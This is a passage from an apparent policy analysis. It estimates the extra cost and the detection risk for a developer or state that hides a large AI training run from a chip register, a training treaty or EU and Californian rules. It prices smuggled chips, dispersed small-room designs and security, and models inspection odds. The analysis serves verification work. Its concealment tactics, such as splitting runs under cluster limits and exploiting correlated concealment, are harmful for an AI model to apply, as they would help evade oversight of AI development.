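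The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an American indictment involving a purchase order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. That is about $281,000 each, not far above the $250,000 such a server cost in 2025. If the allegations are true, the smuggler bought the servers at close to the normal price, and the mark-up was added later in the supply chain.

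### Scarcity and illegality

Part of the mark-up pays sellers and middlemen for the risk and trouble of breaking the law, and the rest comes from buyers competing for too few chips. The two are easiest to separate in late 2025, when smuggled chips were plentiful and renting chips cost less in China than in the US. A B300 server then cost 10–20% more in China than in the US. Importers owe 13% value-added tax on ordinary goods, so if the quoted price included tax, sellers received very little for the risk. The broker's fee was also small. Caijing reported an offer of $5,000 per server, about 1% of the American price. The 50% mark-up on the B200 in July 2025 suggests that illegality could add more than this, but scarcity may already have caused some of that mark-up.

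The ban on selling B300s to China was in force throughout 2026, yet the price rose more than fivefold. The Standard's sources attribute the rise to the Supermicro prosecution, which sharply reduced supply, and to strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Prosecutions also lead sellers to charge more for the risk, so scarcity doesn't explain all of the rise. But an increase from 15% to at least 150% is hard to explain by risk alone, especially as one trader claimed that people in the business were earning about $15 million a month.

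Mark-ups can be large even when the exporting country allows the sale. In January 2026, H200 servers that Washington had approved for export sold for 50% above the normal price because Chinese customs officers were holding shipments at the border. The US approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Insider, but Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, reported only small shipments by September.

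The effects of a new US rule in November 2026 show that the shortage is local. The rule restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers outside China then offered thousands of B300s they had meant for data centres with Chinese customers. The hourly rent of a B300 in the US fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19, according to Freedom Bunker, while rents in China rose by nearly 10%. A worldwide shortage would have raised rents in both countries.

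The quoted price in an illegal market leaves out some costs. On 8 September, a dealer offered B300 servers for delivery in four to eight weeks at 10.3 million yuan, about a third less than the price for immediate delivery. The discount partly reflects the chance that the server never arrives. Under that dealer's contract, a seller who sold the server to someone else owed the buyer 30% of the price. Caijing gives the example of a seller who agreed to 7 million yuan and then found another buyer could be charged 13 million. After paying a 2.1 million yuan penalty, the seller would still be almost 4 million better off. A covert developer could hardly take such a seller to court. If one order in ten failed and the buyer lost the whole payment, the effective price would rise by 11%.

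### From export controls to a training treaty

Neither the EU nor California requires chips to be registered, so a firm hiding a run from their regulators today buys chips at the normal price, and *a* is 1. A Chinese developer who can get Nvidia chips only from smugglers pays a higher price, but the price is the same whether or not it declares the run. Its premium for secrecy is therefore no larger than an American firm's.

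A training treaty with a chip register would differ from export controls in ways that would both raise and lower the price of unrecorded chips. Smugglers today can buy chips at the normal price in any country where their sale is legal, and that supply would shrink if every country recorded its chips. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of B300s, so dealers offer them openly in Shenzhen's electronics market. If China signed the treaty, buyers would also be breaking Chinese law, and open dealing would probably end unless the state tolerated it.

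But there might be far fewer buyers. Most Chinese demand today comes from companies that want to make money running models for customers. Under a treaty they could do this with registered chips, which might also be cheaper if developers no longer needed them for large training runs. That would leave only the few buyers who wanted to train in secret. A vendor also told the Washington Post that demand falls once the price gets too high.

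An order large enough for the reference run would also push up the price. The run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the largest stock that anyone in Caijing's report claims for Shenzhen is 1,000 B300 servers, or 8,000 chips, and others in the report doubt that it exists. Rahman's design for a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs only 544 chips.

If a treaty had no working register, the 2025 mark-ups of 15% to 50% would be the better guide to its effect on chip prices. With a register and serious enforcement, two to four times the normal price seems a fair range for orders of a few thousand chips. There is no market evidence for an order of 100,000.

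### What a chip register would change

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should track chips more than data centres, partly because so few companies make advanced chips that the supply chain is easy to watch. Inspectors would first locate existing chips through declarations and site visits, and then make sure that none are moved unnoticed. This works only if inspectors can prevent smuggling.

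The register that Rahman recommends would record each chip's holder, transfers and removal from service. It would be especially useful against dispersed runs, which need more chips. A register of only large clusters would leave small lots in ordinary trade, and their price would barely change.

A register reduces the number of untracked chips but is unlikely to eliminate them. If it missed 1% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's, about 17,000 H100-equivalents would be untracked, which is far too few for the reference run but enough for a thousand rooms with sixteen each. Small runs remain affordable even at very high chip prices. Rahman's hardware for a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1.6 million, and at four times the price it would cost $6.4 million. Hardware for the 10²⁵ design would go from $31 million to about $123 million.

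Chips that were in use before the register began are the hardest to cover. Rahman notes that most cannot be fitted with devices that report their location or that stop them working without a licence, so the gap lasts until the chips fail. Meta had one hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1-405B. If every failure destroyed a chip, a stock in constant use would halve in about four years. But many failures can be repaired, and if only one in four destroyed a chip, halving would take 16 years. The illegal stock would shrink faster than a legal one because Nvidia doesn't repair smuggled systems, but chips in storage would hardly wear out.

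As the stock shrank, the price of the remaining chips would probably rise. The price of Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, suggests how this might look. Chinese dealers asked about 200,000 yuan for an A100 server in late 2025 and up to 600,000 by June 2026, according to the Financial Times. Old chips in limited supply can evidently become much more expensive even as they age. The number of chips a state could keep off the register in the first place matters more to it than the market price.

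### Older chips and Huawei's chips

A developer who can't get Nvidia's best chips can use older or less efficient ones. The table uses Rahman's prices and speeds to compare the cost of the same computing capacity with each chip. The last column assumes that the H100 trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles its speed. Rahman lists no such mode for the other three chips.

| Chip | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent | Relative to an H100 at 16 bits | Relative to an H100 at 8 bits |
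|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | $7,000 | $22,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $26,000 | $43,000 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | $16,000 | $49,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The A100 costs slightly less than the H100 for the same 16-bit speed and has much more memory relative to its speed, which is why it appears in several of Rahman's cheapest designs. Its price already reflects a tight market, since eight A100s with Rahman's allowance for the rest of the server cost about $92,000, roughly what Chinese dealers were asking after the price had tripled.

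Switching from H100s to Huawei's Ascend 910C would add 43% to the cost of the reference run at 16 bits and 146% at 8 bits. The option to switch should limit what smugglers can charge for H100s. A buyer who could use either chip would choose Huawei's once the mark-up on an H100 passed 70% for 16-bit training, or 240% for 8-bit training.

Chinese buyers are paying mark-ups of about that size or more for B300s, apparently because Huawei's chips are both a poor substitute and hard to get. Tom's Hardware reports that output of Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, is still limited and that its software is well behind Nvidia's. Huawei designed that chip for running models, so it may be worse for training them. If Huawei's output and software improved, the highest price a covert developer would pay for a smuggled chip would fall, and a register that covered only Nvidia's chips would do little to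 raise the cost of hiding.

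## The cost of secrecy in time, staff and security

Chips, power and buildings have market prices. A covert run can also take longer and require extra security and more expensive staff, none of which appears on an equipment bill. There is good evidence on the cost of delay, but very little on the cost of hidden buildings or secret staff.

### How long a run should last

A developer who must finish a model by a certain date can buy chips and start now, or wait for better chips and have less time to use them. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a study for Epoch AI, calculates the run length that gives the most computation for a fixed budget. Suppose the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a steady rate g. Extending a run of length L by a short time d increases computing time by a fraction d/L, but the developer must buy the chips earlier, which lowers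 their speed by a fraction of about gd. The two effects balance when L = 1/g.

Training methods and budgets also improve while the developer waits, so their growth rates are added to the hardware rate:

T = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of investment)

T is the longest sensible run, in years. Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so software that becomes three times as efficient every year counts as 1.10. Rahman applies the formula to today's growth rates and to those expected under the draft treaty:

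| | Hardware, per year | Software, per year | Investment, per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.37 times (0.31) | 3 times (1.10) | 3.5 times (1.25) | 4.5 months |
| Under the draft treaty | 1.06 times (0.06) | 1.5 times (0.41) | 1.03 times (0.03) | 740 days |

The treaty is meant to stop progress in AI chips and methods, but Rahman, after corresponding with its drafters, assumes it would only slow that progress.

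The formula's limit is the run length that gets the most computation for the money, and a run can exceed it. A run twice as long still gets 74% as much computation for the same money, and a run half as long gets 82%. It is also unclear whether the formula should include investment growth. Sevilla and colleagues show that growing budgets give a developer no reason to wait if it can add new chips to a run in progress. Epoch AI therefore leaves investment out of its newer estimate and gets 8.6 months at today's growth rates, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Under the treaty's growth rates, leaving it out only raises the limit from 740 days to about 790.

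Developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 blog post, tested the formula on 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which was shorter than all but the lowest of the limits the formula gave at the time. But the average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computing speed each dollar bought. The post also criticizes the formula for ignoring what chips are worth after a run, though this matters less for a covert developer who has to abandon them. In a comment on the post, a defender of the formula argues that an upper limit of about a year still holds, but agrees that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

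The limit affects the cost of Rahman's cheapest hidden runs, which take up to two years. That length is sensible under the treaty, but not for a firm hiding a 10²⁵ FLOP run from European regulators today. The firm would need nearly three times as many rooms to finish in 8.6 months, and more than five times as many to finish in 4.5 months. Buying the hardware would then cost about $87 million to $166 million instead of $31 million, not counting the training efficiency lost by using more rooms.

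### What a delay costs

A covert run is likely to finish late. At a training efficiency of 0.6, the middle estimate for fourteen sites, the reference run's chips would need about seven months instead of a little over four. The developer could finish on time with two-thirds more chips, and the cost formula already includes those extra chip-hours. Delay therefore needs to be counted separately only when the developer can't get more chips quickly, which would often be true for a buyer of unrecorded chips.

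Three months matter more when the field is moving faster. At today's rates of hardware and software progress, a rival who started three months later with the same budget would get 42% more effective computation, compared with only 12% more at the treaty's rates.

Revenue per gigawatt-year, the income a developer earns in a year from each gigawatt of data-centre capacity, gives a price in dollars. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a calculation for a 330-megawatt campus in Louisiana from The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*. If the campus opened one month early, Anthropic could earn an extra $1.3 billion or more while paying about $200 million to rent chips. Revenue of $1.3 billion would be about $47 billion per gigawatt-year.

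*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports a similar figure from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, of $40 billion a year in revenue for a gigawatt that costs $50 billion to build. Huang sells the chips, so he has an interest in a high number. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) simulates chips running the leading models and gets more than $100 billion, at a cost of about $12 billion. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes a lower figure from Dylan Patel, founder of the same research firm, SemiAnalysis, who says Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt.

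These figures describe chips that serve paying customers, but a leading developer uses most of its chips for other work. Anthropic's revenue was running at over $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, according to Parekh, and Epoch AI cites forecasts that the company will have 5–6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year. Dividing the revenue by 5 gigawatts gives $13 billion per gigawatt-year, which is a slight underestimate because much of that capacity was not yet running in July.

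The lowest estimate differs from the others because the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, modelled what a data centre's owner loses when the site opens late. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. The percentage is small, probably because the owner mostly postpones income instead of losing it.

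The table applies each estimate to the 131 megawatts that the reference run needs.

| Estimate | Dollars per gigawatt-year | Cost of one month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment, loss to the site's owner | $5 billion | $55 million |
| Anthropic's revenue divided by its capacity | $13 billion | $140 million |
| Huang | $40 billion | $440 million |
| Louisiana campus (Parekh) | $47 billion | $520 million |
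| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, simulation | Over $100 billion | Over $1.1 billion |

Anthropic's average is probably the best guide for a firm that hides a run today, because it covers a normal mix of research and sales. At that price, a three-month delay costs about $430 million, or 43% of the cost of the reference run. This is nearly as much as the extra computing costs at an efficiency of 0.6. If the chips would otherwise have served waiting customers, the loss could reach $1.5 billion.

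These prices can change quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on computing in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors find that buyers who rent computing for three to six months pay about $40 million per megawatt-year, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts, although the contracts also differ in date, chips and the buyer's credit.

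At these revenues, the price of electricity hardly matters. Parekh cites an energy analyst's estimate that a commercial AI data centre could have paid $5,631 per MWh in the third quarter of 2026 and still earned a return. That price is many times the cost of off-grid power.

These revenue figures would not apply under the draft treaty, because a developer could not openly sell an illegally trained model and slower progress would keep the model competitive for longer. A delay would therefore cost little more than interest and the ageing of the chips. A declared run can also be delayed while it waits for a grid connection or the treaty's inspectors, but a covert developer avoids the wait for inspectors.

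Delay reduces what the hidden model earns without adding to the cost of building it, so the developer deducts it from the model's value, and the cost formula has no term for it.

### Security

A declared developer also has to protect its model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that sites training leading models hold the model weights (the trained parameters), secret algorithms and training data in one place, and so attract both foreign states and disloyal insiders. Any developer who takes this threat seriously already pays for guards, background checks and restricted access, so only a secret developer's security spending beyond that adds to the cost premium.

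The most demanding standard is Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. It means protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a first version of such a standard for AI data centres in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and argue that it has to be designed around researchers' productivity.

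RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a site of this kind for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses one-way data links. RAND says developers could build such a site today with proven technology, but that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make it unsuitable for general use. It would be even less suitable for training, because researchers often change the software during a run and dispersed sites have to exchange updates in both directions.

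Few declared developers reach Security Level 5. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start. A covert developer who wanted Security Level 5 would therefore pay more for security than a typical declared developer, but about as much as a declared developer who met the same standard.

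There seems to be no public price for a Security Level 5 training site or an underground AI data centre, so any figure is a guess. If hardened or underground buildings cost twice as much as ordinary ones, the run would cost 12% more at the reference shares and 16% more at the check shares, because buildings make up about a fifth of yearly hardware costs. Epoch AI's construction cost of $12 billion per gigawatt gives a lower figure. At that rate, ordinary buildings for 131 megawatts cost about $1.6 billion, and doubling that would add about $70 million over four months, or 7% of the cost of the run, if the developer kept using the sites. If it abandoned them, it would lose the whole extra $1.6 billion.

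Guards add much less to the cost. Even if each of fourteen hidden sites spent four times the $1 million a year that KPMG gives for an ordinary site, the extra spending over four months would be about $15 million, or 1.5% of the cost of the run.

### Staff

Hardly any evidence exists on how much secrecy adds to the cost of AI researchers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses the question most directly, but it is a blog post that warns readers it may not meet their standards of rigour. It argues that a well-known product makes hiring much easier, because talented people can earn a good salary in many places and choose a company partly for its status. A covert project lacks that status, so it would have to pay more or settle for weaker candidates. According to the post, extreme isolation and monitoring would also make people less productive.

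The same post notes that investors care about user growth and revenue, which a secret project can't show them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the data-centre company IREN pays about 7.1% interest on borrowing for a contract with Microsoft and 9% on borrowing for customers with weaker credit. A similar gap of two percentage points on $3.1 billion of H100s would add about $22 million over the reference run, or 2% of its cost. A gap of ten points would add 11%. An established company that paid for the run out of its general funds would avoid this extra interest, which belongs in the hardware factor, *a*.

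The staff factor, c, can be split into two parts:

c = relative pay ÷ relative output per person

If a covert project pays its staff 25% more than a declared one and each person gets 20% less done, c is 1.25 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.6. All the values for pay and output in the table are guesses, and the evidence supports only their direction.

| Guess | Relative pay | Relative output | c | Premium at shares 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.3 | Premium at shares 0.80 / 0.05 / 0.15 |
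|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 3% | 2% |
| Middle | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 17% | 8% |
| High | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 45% | 23% |

The middle guess requires more people as well as higher pay. At the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed, the reference run's $300 million staff budget pays for about 900 person-years. With 20% less output per person, the same work takes about 1,140 person-years, and each extra person could report the project.

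The value of c depends on how many people have to work in secret. A firm that had to hide only the final run, as under European or Californian law, could restrict only the staff who knew the run's true size. If they accounted for a fifth of the staff budget, the middle guess would give a c of 1.1. For a firm that also had to hide its experiments from the draft treaty's inspectors, 1.6 is the better guess. A state might not have to outbid other employers, since governments have staffed secret weapons programmes by assigning people to them. With ordinary pay and 20% less output, c would be 1.25. The plausible range is therefore about 1.1 to 1.6, with 2.5 as an extreme case.

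AI systems may lower these figures. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a small team could direct thousands of AI workers, which would make secrecy much cheaper. Higher hardware costs would offset part of the savings, because AI workers need chips.

Declared developers also lose some output because they restrict access to protect their own secrets. If those restrictions reduce a declared developer's research output by 10%, the covert project's relative output would be 0.89 instead of 0.8, and the middle guess for c would fall from 1.6 to 1.4.

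## The total cost premium in three worked cases

The factors found so far all enter the same formula for the cost of a covert run relative to a declared one:

Cost ratio = k·a/(u·η) + e·b/η + l·c

The shares k, e and l are 0.6 for hardware, 0.1 for electricity and 0.3 for staff. The relative prices of the three are a, b and c, u is relative utilisation, and η is training efficiency. Three cases show how the premium depends on the way a developer arranges its chips:

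- Case A is one large site that generates its own power.
- Case B is four large sites, each with its own power, joined by dedicated fibre.
- Case C is many rooms, each within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, joined by ordinary internet lines.

### Line by line

The table shows the formula's result for each case, in millions of dollars per $1 billion of declared cost. For now, the calculation assumes that the developer buys chips at the normal price and pays staff no more than a declared developer would.

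| | Declared | Case A | Case B | Case C at 10²⁵ FLOP | Case C, equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 600 | 600 | 656 | 1,622 | 2,595 |
| Electricity | 100 | 124 | 124 | 270 | 432 |
| Staff | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,080 | 2,192 | 3,327 |
| Premium | | 2.4% | 8% | 119% | 233% |
| Premium at shares 0.80 / 0.05 / 0.15 | | 1.2% | 9% | 145% | 283% |

In case A, only the electricity cost changes, rising by the 24% that Curcio gives for complete on-site power. The true increase would be closer to $7 million than $24 million, as the section on off-grid power showed.

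Outages could matter as much as the price. Each 1% of time the chips are idle adds about $6 million to the hardware cost. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), investors know little about how reliable off-grid sites are and may decline to fund them. Case A is cheap partly because it hides little. Its 131-megawatt site stays out of the utility's records but still shows up in satellite images.

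Case B needs a much smaller network than the 23-site plan that Epoch AI costed. Epoch AI assumes that the largest useful batch of data grows with the square root of the amount of training text. By that rule, each step of the reference run, which trains a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, would take about 49 seconds. If the sites spend 5% of that time exchanging gradients, as in Epoch AI's plan, they need a link of about 11 terabits per second, and a single pair of fibres can carry nearly five times as much.

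Almost all of the network's cost is therefore digging. Neighbouring sites in Epoch AI's plan are 210 km apart on average. At that spacing, a ring of four sites needs 840 km of trench, which costs about $45 million. Spread over the life of the fibre, this adds about $2 million to the cost of the run. If the developer used the fibre only once, it would add 4.5%.

The larger cost in case B is idle chips. The table assumes that the chips stop during every exchange and that a fault at any site stops the whole run. If each of the four sites works 99% of the time, all four work at once 96% of the time, so u is 0.96 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.91. Both assumptions are pessimistic, and a competent developer would probably do better than 8%. But each site would still draw about 33 megawatts, more than three times the level at which satellites can reliably find a site.

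Case C uses Rahman's estimates for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 34 rooms, from the section on slow connections. Training efficiency is 0.37, or 0.23 after adjusting for the model's small size. Rooms this small can use an ordinary power supply, so b is 1. The run is much smaller than the reference run, and at the same prices and shares it would cost about $36 million if declared. Dispersal adds about $43 million, or $83 million for a model of equal quality. The more expensive chips in Rahman's design would raise the two premiums to about 140% and 260%.

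With a connection of 1 gigabit per second instead of 100 megabits, the premium falls to 16%, or to 90% at equal quality. Much of case C's deterrent effect therefore depends on the assumption that the developer can't get a fast connection.

### Why the premium grows with the size of the run

A declared developer who wants ten times the computation pays roughly ten times as much. In case C the cost rises faster, because a larger run needs more rooms and each added room makes the others less productive. The table gives the premium for each run size Rahman simulated, first from η alone and then from the simulated cost of the hardware. Neither column includes the adjustment for model quality.

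| Size of run (FLOP) | Rooms | η | Premium from η alone | Premium from hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (treaty ban) | 2 | 0.80 | 18% | 20% |
| 3.3×10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 0.60 | 47% | 60% |
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 34 | 0.37 | 119% | 140% |
| 2.1×10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | 0.26 | 201% | 230% |
| 3.8×10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 0.15 | 389% | 700% |
| 6.6×10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 0.42 | 95% | 2,100% |
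| 10²⁶ (California threshold) | 4,706 | 0.39 | 108% | 2,200% |

Up to GPT-4's size, the two columns stay close, and the rise comes from divergence between copies of the model. At Llama's size, the cheapest design switches to Nvidia's older A100 chips, which cost 1.8 times as much per operation.

Above that size, η alone is badly misleading. It improves because two rooms share each copy of the model, but the rooms spend most of their time waiting for data, so u is about 0.07 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

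Adjusting for quality makes the largest runs look even worse. Rahman's design for 10²⁶ FLOP needs $3.8 billion of hardware but produces a model only as good as one from 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP of well-proportioned training. At Rahman's prices, a single cluster could do that smaller run in the same two years with about $21 million of hardware. Nobody would choose Rahman's design at this scale, so the practical limit for case C is somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, unless connections or training methods improve.

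Rahman points out that dispersed runs also need many more people to buy, install and maintain the equipment. If one technician at $100,000 a year could look after ten rooms (an illustrative ratio), maintaining 34 rooms would cost less than $1 million over two years. Maintaining 4,706 rooms would cost about $94 million, a quarter of the cost of the whole run if declared.

To train a model as large as the reference run's, a developer would need bigger sites, in this case fourteen of just under 10 megawatts joined by slow connections. Each would break the treaty's limit on unregistered clusters, but neither the EU nor California limits clusters. With an η of 0.6, power at 1.5 times the grid price, and the extra buildings, cooling, crews and spares from the section on small sites, the premium is about 66%.

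### Adding chips and staff

The next table adds the costs of secrecy. In the first scenario, the developer hides only the final run, as it could under European or Californian law. It buys chips at the normal price, and staff costs rise by 10%. In the second, it also hides its experiments, as the draft treaty would force it to, so staff costs rise by 60%. It also pays 1.5 times the normal price for chips, the upper end of what Chinese dealers charged in 2025.

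| | Before chip mark-up and secrecy | Final run hidden (a = 1, c = 1.1) | Experiments hidden too (a = 1.5, c = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2.4% | 5% | 50% |
| Case B | 8% | 11% | 59% |
| Fourteen sites, slow connections | 66% | 69% | 136% |
| Case C at 10²⁵ FLOP | 119% | 122% | 218% |
| Case C, equal quality | 233% | 236% | 380% |

A single hidden site stops being cheap once chips are hard to buy. In the second scenario, the mark-up on chips accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points in case A's premium, and staff account for another 18. If a working chip register tripled the price of chips, the premium would reach 140% in case A and 460% in case C.

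Using the same mark-up for every case is a simplification, since a large order would push up the price more than a small one. Still, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The reference run would need about 15% of the median, but those chips already have owners, and many are probably earning money.

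Several of the costs in earlier sections overlap, and adding them all together would overstate the premium:

- Rahman's threefold hardware cost at 10²⁵ FLOP already contains the loss of training efficiency. Dividing it by η would count the same loss twice.
- Methods that tolerate slow connections can also let the remaining sites carry on when one fails. The fourteen-site row therefore takes the low η but leaves out the 13% of working time that stoppages would otherwise cost.
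- A developer either pays for spare generators, which raises b, or loses chip time to outages, which lowers u.
- A developer pays either for enough chips to finish on time or for the delay. Newkirk and colleagues price waiting chips at a market rent of $2.40 an hour, or $175 million a month for 100,000 chips. A company's lost revenue already includes what the chips could have earned, so only one of the two figures belongs in the sum.
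- Depreciation and purchase price are alternatives. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a leading data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. The site for the reference run would thus cost about $4.7 billion to build. A developer who abandoned it would lose that sum less any resale value, in place of the depreciation in the formula.
- A buyer either pays a dealer's mark-up on Nvidia's best chips or switches to chips that cost more per operation. The two increases don't add.

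### Which factors matter most

The table changes one factor at a time from its declared value and keeps the others fixed. The ranges come from the earlier sections on each cost.

| Factor | Range | Premium at shares 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.3 | Premium at shares 0.80 / 0.05 / 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency (η) | 0.80 to 0.15 | 18–397% | 21–482% |
| Chip price (a) | 1.15 to 4 | 9–180% | 12–240% |
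| Utilisation (u) | 1 to 0.625 | 0–36% | 0–48% |
| Power price (b) | 1.05 to 3 | 0.5–20% | 0.3–10% |
| Staff cost (c) | 1.1 to 1.6 | 3–18% | 2–9% |
| Cost of buildings | 1.2 to 2 times normal | 2–12% | 3–16% |

The top three rank in the same order under both sets of shares. The order of the bottom three changes, but the gaps between them are smaller than the uncertainty in any one of their values.

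The second set of shares is probably more accurate for electricity. The inputs to Epoch AI's model of a 1-gigawatt data centre, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, imply a power bill of about $590 million a year, or 7% of the annual cost. That cost leaves out AI researchers. If staff were 30% of the total, electricity would be about 5% of the cost of a run.

The choice of generator barely changes the total cost premium. For its 627-megawatt site in West Texas, S&P Global estimates that 20 years of power would cost $2.9 billion from a gas plant and $6.2 billion from solar panels and batteries. Even if that choice doubled the reference run's electricity cost, it would add only as much to the total as a 17% rise in chip prices. Newkirk and colleagues find that the type of plant matters mainly because some types can start sooner than others. Off-grid solar power is rarely the cheapest per unit of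 energy, but it is the cheapest of their options in 85% of American locations once they count the computing lost while a site waits for power.

An unusual power source adds only a few per cent, because electricity is a small share of the bill. Splitting the hardware multiplies the bill only when the sites are small, the connections are slow and the run is large. Otherwise, splitting costs much less, and the price of chips can easily become the largest item. For example, four large sites with fast links add about 8%, and two rooms can complete a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for about 20% more than a single cluster.

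Changing one factor at a time also misses how the factors compound. A fourfold chip price alone adds 180% to the total cost and an η of 0.37 alone adds 119%, but together they add about 600%.

### Published estimates

There seems to be no published estimate of the whole premium, only of its parts. Rahman's estimate of about three times the hardware cost at 10²⁵ FLOP comes closest. It excludes staff and any chip mark-up. Because staff costs don't triple, it corresponds to a premium of about 140%, not 200%. Curcio's 24% estimate covers only electricity.

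*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state building this unusual kind of hidden site would have to accept significant extra cost and delay, and calls the result "strategically uneconomic" for anyone whose main aim isn't concealment. That fits the figures for purpose-built sites, where expensive buildings matter more than in the three cases, but it can't confirm them.

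Declared runs may also become more expensive. In their summary of a proposal for a verified agreement between the US and China, Rodriguez and Cox report that inspection hardware might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A 1% increase in the declared developer's hardware costs would reduce case A's premium from 2.4% to about 1.8%.

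## The chance of being caught and the penalties that follow

A covert developer pays the cost premium whatever happens. It pays a penalty only if someone finds the run, so the penalty has to be weighted by the chance of discovery:

Expected penalty = p × L

Here p is the probability that the authority finds the run, and L is the loss that follows. The loss can include fines, seized hardware, lost customers and investors, and prison terms for managers. A one-in-ten chance of a $100 million fine counts as much as a certain fine of $10 million, provided the developer could pay the $100 million without going bankrupt.

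### How detection adds up

Suppose the authority has a small chance, q, of finding any given site in any given month. The chance that it misses that site that month is 1 − q. A run with n sites that lasts t months gives the authority n × t chances, and if these are independent, the chance that it misses every time is 1 − q multiplied by itself n × t times. So:

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, Rahman's cheapest design uses 34 rooms for two years, or 816 site-months. With an illustrative q of 0.1% per site-month, the authority has a 56% chance of finding at least one room.

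Nobody has measured q, but nuclear inspections give a sense of its size. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. If AI inspectors made 18 visits a year to buildings picked at random from a list of 1,500, and every hidden room was in a listed building, the chance of visiting any one room in a given month would be 0.1%. With 15,000 buildings on the list, it would be 0.01%. Information that shortens the list, such as an address from an informant, would therefore help inspectors most.

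The table applies three values of q to Rahman's designs and to the fourteen slowly linked sites that could complete the $1 billion reference run in about seven months.

| Run | Site-months | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, 2 rooms | 48 | 0.5% | 5% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3's size, 7 rooms | 168 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, 34 rooms | 816 | 8% | 56% | Over 99% |
| GPT-4's size, 101 rooms | 2,424 | 22% | 91% | Over 99% |
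| Llama 3.1-405B's size, 625 rooms | 15,000 | 78% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Reference run, 14 sites of about 7,000 chips | 98 | 1% | 9% | 63% |

Searching buildings would rarely catch a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because it needs only two rooms. A run of GPT-4's size spread across small rooms would probably be caught within two years. The fourteen larger sites would operate for few site-months in total, but a site with 7,000 chips is much easier to find than a room with sixteen, so 1% is a better guess than 0.1% for the monthly chance of finding each one.

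The count of months should include the time it takes to equip the rooms and the time the chips stay in them after the run. Adding three months of preparation and six months of later use would raise the chance of being caught from 56% to 67%.

Finishing sooner increases the risk from searches, because a shorter run needs more rooms and loses more efficiency. By Rahman's figures, 101 rooms could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just under a year, but they would use about 1,150 site-months instead of 816. The chance of discovery rises from 56% to 68%.

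### Where the formula can mislead

The formula assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently of the others. Hidden rooms are likely to have the same type of equipment, the same suppliers and the same managers, so whatever protects one from discovery may protect them all. In the extreme case, the authority finds either every room or none, so 34 rooms give it no better chance of a discovery than one, and p falls to 2%.

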